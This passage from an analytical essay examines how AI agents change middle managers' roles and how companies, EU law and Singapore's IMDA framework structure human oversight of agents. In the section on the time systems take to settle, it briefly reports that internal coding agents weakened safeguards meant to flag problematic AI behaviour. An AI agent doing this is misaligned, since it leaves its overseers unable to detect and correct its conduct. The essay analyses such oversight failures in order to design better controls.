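Control over computing decisions is probably the condition that matters most, because middle managers did better where they had it. They have it only partly with agents. Managers can write an agent's instructions without knowing how to program, and Staufer and colleagues found that eight of the 13 business platforms in their index use AI to help people design agents. If an agent has the same access rights as its user, as in one of the cases described by Pan and colleagues, a section head's agent can do whatever the section head is allowed to do. The company then copies its existing hierarchy into the software, and middle managers keep their authority.

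Middle managers have less control over agents connected to a company's main systems. In 17 of the 20 interview cases, teams had built their own software to run the agents, partly to connect them to internal systems and partly for security. A middle manager who wants to change such an agent has to ask the engineers, much as managers in the 1960s had to ask the data-processing department. If the agents run on a shared platform, an administrator can withdraw a permission from every department at once. Executives who dislike what middle managers are doing with their agents can therefore take back control far more quickly than they could have removed a department's own computers.

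None of these studies reports which managers may change an agent's permissions, so we can't say how common each arrangement is. A survey that asked this, and counted middle managers at the same companies a few years later, would do more to settle the dispute than another survey of how many companies use AI.

### Collating information for executives

This condition has weakened the most. British executives in the 1990s still needed middle managers partly because they refused to use a keyboard, whereas senior leaders now use AI more than anyone who works for them. They can ask an agent for the state of a project in the same words they would use to ask a manager. The consulting firm Deloitte predicts that the "relay" layers in the middle will shrink as people spend less effort gathering, summarising and routing work. It expects people to take on new roles overseeing AI and handling exceptions.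 Deloitte advises on such reorganisations, but its description of the work is reasonable.

However, the Gallup figures measure how often people use AI, not what they ask it, so frequent use doesn't prove that executives get their information this way. A vice-president who uses AI every day to polish speeches may still need someone to explain why one office is behind schedule, especially if nobody there has written down the reason.

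The vice-president may also want someone to vouch for the answer. When a middle manager presents the figures, the vice-president can ask how sure the manager is and hold the manager responsible if the figures are wrong. An agent can give its sources, but the company can't discipline it. If executives care about this, they will keep asking managers to sign off reports that agents wrote. That would preserve some managers' jobs, but approving a report takes much less time than compiling one, so each manager could cover more projects.

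### Unstructured work

Earlier computers left unstructured work to people, but agents can now do much of it. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, Ethan Mollick cites a comparison in which two versions of GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 72% of the time, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Managers can no longer assume that a task with messy documents and no fixed procedure is safe from automation.

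But people call a task "unstructured" either because nobody can say in advance how to do it or because nobody can tell soon afterwards whether it was done well. Agents have largely overcome the first difficulty. The second varies with the work. Pan and colleagues found that programmers could test an agent's code within minutes, while a team whose agent worked on insurance approvals learned about mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays to patients' treatment. A better model may make fewer such mistakes, but the company still has to wait to find out whether it has.

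Much of what middle managers do is hard to check in this way. If a manager moves a capable employee to another team, the results may take a year to appear, and by then other things will have changed. An executive therefore has little evidence of whether an agent would have chosen better. Companies may let agents take over the unstructured tasks whose results they can check quickly and keep people on the rest. Keum and Wang found that the gap between senior and junior employees in mentions of AI was smaller in occupations that require frequent decisions or a lot of interaction with people, which they take as a sign of AI's current limits.

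So the condition still holds, but for a smaller share of the work. It also gives managers a slightly perverse incentive to keep their work vague, because documenting their decisions and following up the results helps the company test an agent against them, which makes them easier to replace.

### The time systems take to settle

Slow change gave earlier managers time to learn a system and sometimes to get it altered. The business school IESE notes that electricity took 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because companies first had to find new ways of organising work around it. According to the economist Raffaella Sadun, companies everywhere could buy information technology, but American ones got more out of it because they already had flexible, decentralised management. There may be a similar gap with AI. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* attributes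 differences in adoption partly to management and incentives. It describes a survey in the United States and six European countries, in which 43% of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026.

Agents are improving much faster than companies usually reorganise. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company measured how well coding agents did the tasks that its own researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

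| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. The agents succeeded more often at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents. They overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understate it if researchers began assigning harder tasks of the same length. Outside evaluators have also found rapid progress, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that it is getting harder to measure.

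AI laboratories are not typical companies. Their employees understand agents better than almost anyone, and much of their work is code, which a computer can test. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or well over $500,000 in a working year. Few companies would spend that much on an office worker, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, while other industries had barely started using agents.

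The objection is right about how quickly ordinary companies will change. Nothing in OpenAI's figures suggests that an insurer will double the share of work it gives to agents in seven months. The objection is weaker when applied to what agents can do, because other companies can buy agents built on OpenAI's models and will get the same improvements whether or not they have reorganised. Results also vary by task inside the laboratory. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Many middle managers do work that is closer to monitoring a process and reporting problems than to programming, though a training run produces far better records than a sales team does.

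Even if agents improve quickly, companies may take a long time to settle into a new arrangement, or may never settle. Pan and colleagues found that a new model could disrupt an agent's instructions and tests, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones. Suppose a company takes fourteen months to work out which decisions its agents may make. At OpenAI's pace, the agents' success rate could have doubled and nearly doubled again by then, and the limits the company had agreed on would be far out of date. Managers would lack an advantage their predecessors had, a stable system to master, but they would have more opportunities to renegotiate the limits, as the interaction view predicts.

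Companies sometimes restrict AI agents even as the agents improve. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI restricted its models' internet access in 2026 after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Its agents were becoming more capable during the same months. A determinist who expects more capable agents to be given more scope has to allow for such restrictions, because a more capable agent can also do more damage with the same permissions.

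### Whether new information still creates new work

Agents produce more reports, drafts and proposals than people did, and someone has to decide what to do with them. Participants in the study of 12 software companies worried about losing track of their own code because agents wrote it faster than people could review it. One said agents tended to write more code than a problem needed. The start-up founders who had formally adopted AI were more likely than the others to have created new roles and hired people with different skills. So this condition holds for now, and managers have new work.

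One Useful Thing gives the example of a task that would take a person seven hours and that an AI would complete successfully 72% of the time. Someone who tries the AI first, spends an hour evaluating each answer and redoes the failures would save about three hours per task on average. The successes save about five hours per task (72% of seven), but evaluating the answers and dealing with the AI takes about two.

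With those two hours of overhead, the AI is worth trying on a seven-hour task even if it succeeds only 30% of the time. An agent that usually fails could therefore still save a company a little time, even while managers spend their days evaluating its work. The saving grows as the agent improves, but evaluation takes just as long unless someone decides to do less of it.

In the past, new information led managers to take on decisions they couldn't have made before. Evaluating an agent's output instead replaces work that managers or their staff already did. It is also easier to take away. Founders who had formally adopted AI were more likely to say that problems reached their managers less often, since employees could solve them with AI. In the refund example, staff check 200 requests a day when the limit is £50. If the finance director raises the limit to £200, their remaining work falls to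 50 checks a day. The director would want evidence that the agent's error rate had fallen far enough, and most of that evidence would come from the people doing the checks.

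## What each view implies for the design of oversight

Middle managers have always done a lot of checking that isn't in their job descriptions. For example, a section head compiling the monthly figures notices that one depot's fuel bill looks too low and rings the depot to ask why. An agent can now compile the figures. If the company then removes the section head, it loses the person who would have rung the depot, just as its agents produce more figures to check.

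Advice on flattening companies tends to cover oversight only briefly. Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* argues that AI lets companies remove layers "provided they maintain instrumented governance and controls", meaning controls that software records and measures. That condition covers much of human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Someone still has to decide which of an agent's actions need a check, who does it and how long it may take. The three views lead to different oversight designs because they expect different things to weaken the checks.

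### If technology and competition decide

On the determinist view, firms will trim any review that costs more than it visibly saves. They pay for review every month, but skipping it may not cost them anything for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends £300,000 a year on checks that prevent one £5 million mistake every ten years on average. The checks are worth having because they save an average of £500,000 a year. But a rival that drops them has a 90% chance of avoiding the mistake in any one year, and a 59% chance of avoiding it for five. By then the rival may have cut its prices, and the careful company's shareholders will be questioning the need for checks. Harm to outsiders, such as job applicants whom an agent wrongly rejects, may never appear in the company's accounts.

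A company's own policy is therefore a weak safeguard, because executives can drop it when margins shrink. The limits have to be set outside the firm, where they bind its rivals too, or built into systems that executives can't easily change. For example, a bank could refuse any payment above £10,000 that is authorised only by an agent's credentials.

A determinist should also prefer limits that companies can't satisfy by hurrying, such as a spending cap or a compulsory delay before deleting records. If a rule requires a person to approve each action, competition will push companies to spend less time on each approval. Liability for damage works differently, by making the company pay for harm that it could otherwise ignore. The weakness of this design is that lawmakers and banks know little about the work and will set some limits in the wrong place.

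### If managers decide

On the choice view, the main danger is that the people who set agents' limits gain by widening them. A vice-president who has promised savings gains when an agent needs fewer checks, and so does a department head whose standing depends on how many agents the department runs. The design must therefore assign the limits to a named person who gains nothing from widening them. Companies already apply this rule to purchasing when they bar the employee who orders goods from approving the invoice.

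In the example of the refund agent, the finance director could raise the limit on unchecked refunds from £50 to £200. If the director's bonus depends on the cost of customer service, someone else should make the final decision, such as the head of internal audit. But the staff who supply most of the evidence about the agent's mistakes lose work when the limit rises, so they have a reason to count doubtful cases as errors. The company therefore needs someone independent of both the director and these staff to draw a random sample of refunds and measure the error rate.

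Naming the person also gives employees someone to argue with.

Independent people cost money, though, and are easy to mistake for overhead. Cloudflare's chief executive counted internal auditors among the "measurers" who made up most of its layoffs. In a start-up with 16 employees, the founder sets the agent's scope, profits from widening it and judges whether it works, so these roles can hardly be separated.

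### If technology and managers shape each other

On the interaction view, any limit on an agent goes out of date, because people learn new ways to use the agent and developers keep changing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly argues that an agent's level of autonomy "should not be static". It recommends that whoever delegates a task keep monitoring it, and move it to another agent or a person if performance drops. A company that followed this advice would review the agent's scope during ordinary use, after every model change and whenever workarounds appear.

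After a model update, the retailer can't rely on the error rate it measured for the old model. Suppose it lets its agent pay refunds of up to £200 without approval only if fewer than 0.2% of the agent's decisions are wrong. To be 95% confident that the updated agent meets this standard, the retailer would need staff to check about 1,500 decisions and find no mistakes, which would take 50 hours at two minutes each. The retailer could return the limit to £50 until the checks are finished.

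Workarounds are harder to spot. Staff who are tired of angry customers might learn to have the agent split a £90 refund into two of £45. The payment system would record two permitted payments, and an auditor who checked only whether the £50 limit was working would find that it was. The auditor would learn more by asking why staff split the refund. Perhaps approvals take three days, or the limit is too low for the goods the retailer now sells. If a company only punishes workarounds, staff will mostly learn to hide them. Beta Corporation stopped its consultants from bypassing their software, but it also made the software less rigid.

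### Where the designs agree and where they conflict

| | Technology and competition decide | Managers decide | They shape each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main danger** | Rivals that check less | People who gain from a wider scope | Limits that no longer fit the work |
| **Who sets the limits** | Lawmakers, banks, insurers | A named person with nothing to gain | Overseers, together with the people who use the agent |
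| **When limits change** | Rarely | When that person agrees | After model changes, workarounds or new uses |
| **Weak point** | Slow and distant from the work | Needs independent staff | Every review is another chance to loosen the limits |

All three designs need a record of what the agent did, a way to stop it and an accurate measure of its mistakes. Under all three, a written instruction to the agent is too weak a limit on irreversible actions.

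The two views conflict over how quickly limits on an agent should be changeable. The determinist wants limits that are hard to remove, but such limits are also hard to correct when they turn out to be wrong. An overseer's independence also conflicts with knowledge of the agent. Someone with no stake in an agent's scope probably doesn't work with it and will be the last to hear about a workaround. The people who know most about how it behaves have jobs or budgets that depend on it.

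A company can ease both conflicts by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. Anyone who works with the refund agent could lower its limit at once if the agent seemed to be misreading the policy. Only the head of internal audit could raise the limit again, and only up to a ceiling that the bank enforces. Staff who fear for their jobs could abuse this by lowering the limit for no good reason, so the head of audit would need to review each reduction within a day or two.

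### Calling the agent an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name a company gives an agent affects how carefully managers check its work. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company that calls its agent Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

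About a week after the survey, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human-resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. Wiles and colleagues told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups. After dropping managers who failed an attention check, the researchers had results for 813.

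Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference. In companies that already had agents on the chart, it made a large one:

| Managers in companies with agents on the chart | Drafts from an "AI tool" | Drafts from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
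| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Managers' accuracy scores fell by 16%, and their requests for further review rose by 44%. The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. Requesting review was financially risky because managers earned money if they had caught less than half the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. When requests were free, almost everyone made them. The human employee's name produced no similar drop in accuracy, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result.

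Wiles told HCAMag in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that these managers were "kicking it down the road". But their extra requests for review had some basis, because they matched the managers' actual performance better than the tool group's requests did. As a rough calculation, suppose the documents contain 100 errors and a second reviewer catches 37% of those the first one missed. When the AI is labeled a tool, first reviewers catch 37 errors and second reviewers, who see half the documents, catch about 12 more. When it is labeled an employee, first reviewers catch 30 and second reviewers about 19. The company finds about 49 errors either way, but with the employee label it needs a second review of 72% of the documents instead of 50%. A company that has removed a layer of managers may have nobody to do those reviews.

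The result has some weaknesses. It depends on about 190 managers across three groups, if the share with agents on the chart was the same in the experiment as in the survey. Companies with agents on the chart also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or managers' use of AI produced the same pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the name. Managers read that they had recently started using the tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, so some may have assumed that ALEX-3 had proved reliable. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

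Since the documents were identical, the AI's capability can't explain why managers checked them less well. An executive who gives an agent a job title can weaken oversight without changing anything the agent does, which supports the choice view. But the title mattered only where companies had already made agents part of the formal structure. That is closer to the interaction view, in which people's past use of a technology gives it its meaning. The experiment doesn't bear on how many managers a company keeps, and a determinist could add that companies whose managers miss errors will eventually do worse.

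Wiles and colleagues recommend that every agent have a named human owner and that companies set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions. Naming an owner solves the problem of people blaming the agent. The choice view implies that this isn't enough, because the natural owner is the head of the department that uses the agent, who often has the most to gain from giving it more scope. A company can hold the owner responsible for the agent's mistakes and have someone else decide what the agent may do.

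### How many agents one person can oversee

Span of control applies to agents as well as people. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number because it depends on the field, how capable the agents and the overseer are, and how much the organisation values reliability relative to cost. Farach's minimum time per subordinate may also apply to agents, but nobody has tested that.

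If reviewing the agents' actions is what takes up the overseer's time, a simple formula gives the span:

agents per person = minutes available for review / (consequential actions per agent × minutes per check × share of actions checked)

Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day, each agent takes 20 consequential actions a day, and each check takes three minutes. Checking every action takes an hour per agent, so the reviewer can oversee 6 agents. If the company checks only one action in five, each agent needs 12 minutes of review and the reviewer can oversee 30.

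| | 6 agents, every action checked | 30 agents, one action in five checked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 120 | 600 |
| Actions checked | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong actions, if 2% are wrong | 2.4 | 12 |
| Wrong actions missed, if checks never fail | 0 | 9.6 |
| Wrong actions missed, if checks catch 41% of errors | 1.4 | 11 |

The last row uses the share of errors that managers in the experiment caught when they thought a tool had written the drafts. With 30 agents, the reviewer works just as hard and finds just as many errors, but far more get through. Whether that matters depends on what an error costs. If each one costs £20, the 9.6 missed errors cost £192 a day, much less than the four extra reviewers the company would need to check everything. At £2,000 each, they cost £19,200 a day, and hiring the reviewers would be much cheaper.

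Random checks are good at finding faults that recur. If a company checks one in five actions at random and a misunderstanding spoils ten, it has an 89% chance of checking at least one of the ten. But a single mistaken action has an 80% chance of going unchecked. Sampling therefore suits actions that the company can reverse, since it can correct all ten once it finds the fault.

The company needs to check irreversible actions before they happen. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how reversible they are, and would supervise a financial trade or an e-mail to a customer more strictly than a draft. If 4 of each agent's 20 actions are irreversible, checking those 4 also takes 12 minutes, so one person can still oversee 30 agents. But the company would no longer randomly sample the other 16, so it would have no chance of noticing a recurring fault in them. Checking one of those 16 as well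 would take 15 minutes per agent, so one person could oversee 24 agents.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest dividing a task until a person or an automatic test can verify each piece. This works well for software and for parts of a manager's work, such as reconciling invoices. It is hard to see how it would work for deciding which of two people should lead a team. Tomašev and colleagues add that for some critical tasks, close monitoring may make an agent more expensive than a person, in which case the company should give the work to a person.

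The numbers in the example are optimistic. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between tasks make it harder to spot errors. If regaining context adds one minute to each check, the reviewer can fully oversee four or five agents instead of six. The example also assumes that the reviewer has 360 minutes, or six hours, a day for checking. A middle manager who has a team to run and can spare 90 minutes a day could check all of one agent's work and half of a second's. A company that gives managers bigger teams and more agents at the same time is assuming that they can spend the same hours on both.

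### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act sets some limits from outside the firm, as the determinist design recommends. Its main oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build them in, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

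*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on those workers.

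Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. There are now two starting dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in the areas listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

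Annex III matters more for middle managers. According to the National Law Review, it includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore likely to come under the rules, while one that pays refunds or writes progress reports probably won't. Systems in service before the starting date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption for existing systems gives companies a reason to introduce agents before December 2027. Lawyers will also argue about whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change, and supporters of the interaction view would say that it should.

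The articles partly match the design that the choice view implies, because Article 26 requires the overseer to have authority. But they don't require the overseer to be independent, so a company could appoint the executive who profits most from the agent. They also set no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of agents per person. Article 26 explicitly leaves companies free to organise their own resources for oversight. A determinist would expect competition to push companies to use that freedom to reduce oversight.

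### Singapore's framework for agents

The EU wrote its rules for AI systems in general, while Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. IMDA published the current version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, so a company under pressure can ignore it.

IMDA accepts that watching everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, so it recommends that companies require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as normal. For riskier actions, it prefers building limits into the system over relying on the agent to follow instructions. If the human supervisor is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse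 by default.

IMDA gives boards, executives and department heads the job of setting permitted uses and limits on data. This names the people responsible, as the choice view requires, but doesn't separate them from those who gain. The accounting firm PwC's Singapore business, one of IMDA's case studies, divides the work further for an agent system that drafts sections of reports. One person owns the use of the system, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and handles model changes, and specialists approve the text. This arrangement is sensible, but its strength depends on whether the risk team can overrule the owner or only advise.

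IMDA also wants companies to define which changes trigger a new review, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. Permissions can also expire. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Reading files needs no approval. CodeBuddy requires approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when the user has already allowed commands of that kind. Users or their organisations can choose stricter or looser default settings for each project to suit the work, but this means an engineer with a deadline can loosen the limits.

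### Whether human review becomes a formality

All these designs rely at some point on a person's checks, which critics say tend to become a formality. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The example of the invented reviewer with 30 agents shows how easily a check can lose its value. In the same 360 minutes, the reviewer could spend 36 seconds on every action instead of three minutes on one in five, but 36 seconds is barely enough to open a file. The company could still truthfully report that a person had approved all 600 actions, which sounds safer than sampling.

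Better agents can make the problem worse. If only 0.2% of actions are wrong, someone who carefully checks 120 a day will find a mistake about once every four working days, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues had far more errors to find and nothing else to do for 20 minutes. They still missed more than half, though they were also trying to get through as many documents as possible.

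Reviewers may even have good reasons to check less. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to themselves. In the model, some rational, unbiased workers still delegate too much to the AI. The paper also cites earlier findings that people oversee AI less when their workload is heavy, and rely on it more for hard tasks, where it is less accurate. Telling reviewers about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, won't give them more time or a better reason to check.

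One reply is that companies can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, as IMDA suggests. Few overrulings may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but they may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If the agent's error rate is 0.2%, a perfect reviewer would overrule it once in 500 actions. Response times are better evidence, since nobody reads a ten-page contract in 36 seconds, but a reviewer can also leave the contract open for longer without reading it.

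Companies would learn more by copying the experiment and planting errors. If a company inserts 50 wrong actions over three months and its reviewers catch 20, it knows their catch rate is very roughly 40% and can estimate how many real mistakes get through. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which should help them stay alert. The system would have to block any planted action that a reviewer approved. This is the most convincing reply because it measures how well review works instead of leaving that to argument. An outside inspector could also ask for the catch rate, which would make it harder for companies to compete by hurrying.

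Another response is to ask people for fewer approvals, so that each one gets proper attention. This works only if the company lets reviewers spend the saved time on the approvals that remain. If it cuts both approvals and reviewers by four-fifths, each approval gets no more attention than before. On the determinist view, most companies will be tempted to make both cuts.

IMDA also suggests having agents monitor other agents, which would solve the problem of volume. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that systems that rely on too few kinds of agent are likely to fail together. Nearly all prominent agents run on one of three families of models, so a monitor may well miss the same things as the agent it watches. Companies can reduce this risk by using a different developer's model as the monitor and having people check a sample of what the monitor approves.

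Defenders of human approval also argue that requiring a manager to sign off is useful even when the manager checks little, because someone is then accountable for the result. That accountability gives the manager a reason to check more carefully, provided the manager can slow the agent down or refuse its actions. If a manager must approve 600 actions a day and is blamed for the ten that go wrong, the arrangement mainly protects the executives who set the pace from blame.

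The objection is therefore much stronger for some kinds of work than others. A director who approves four dismissals a month can read every file, so requiring a human decision is a real safeguard. For hundreds of small refunds a day, a payment cap and a carefully checked sample will probably protect the company better than requiring approval for each one. From December 2027, in the high-risk areas that EU law covers, the authorities may have to decide whether a reviewer with 36 seconds per decision has the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.
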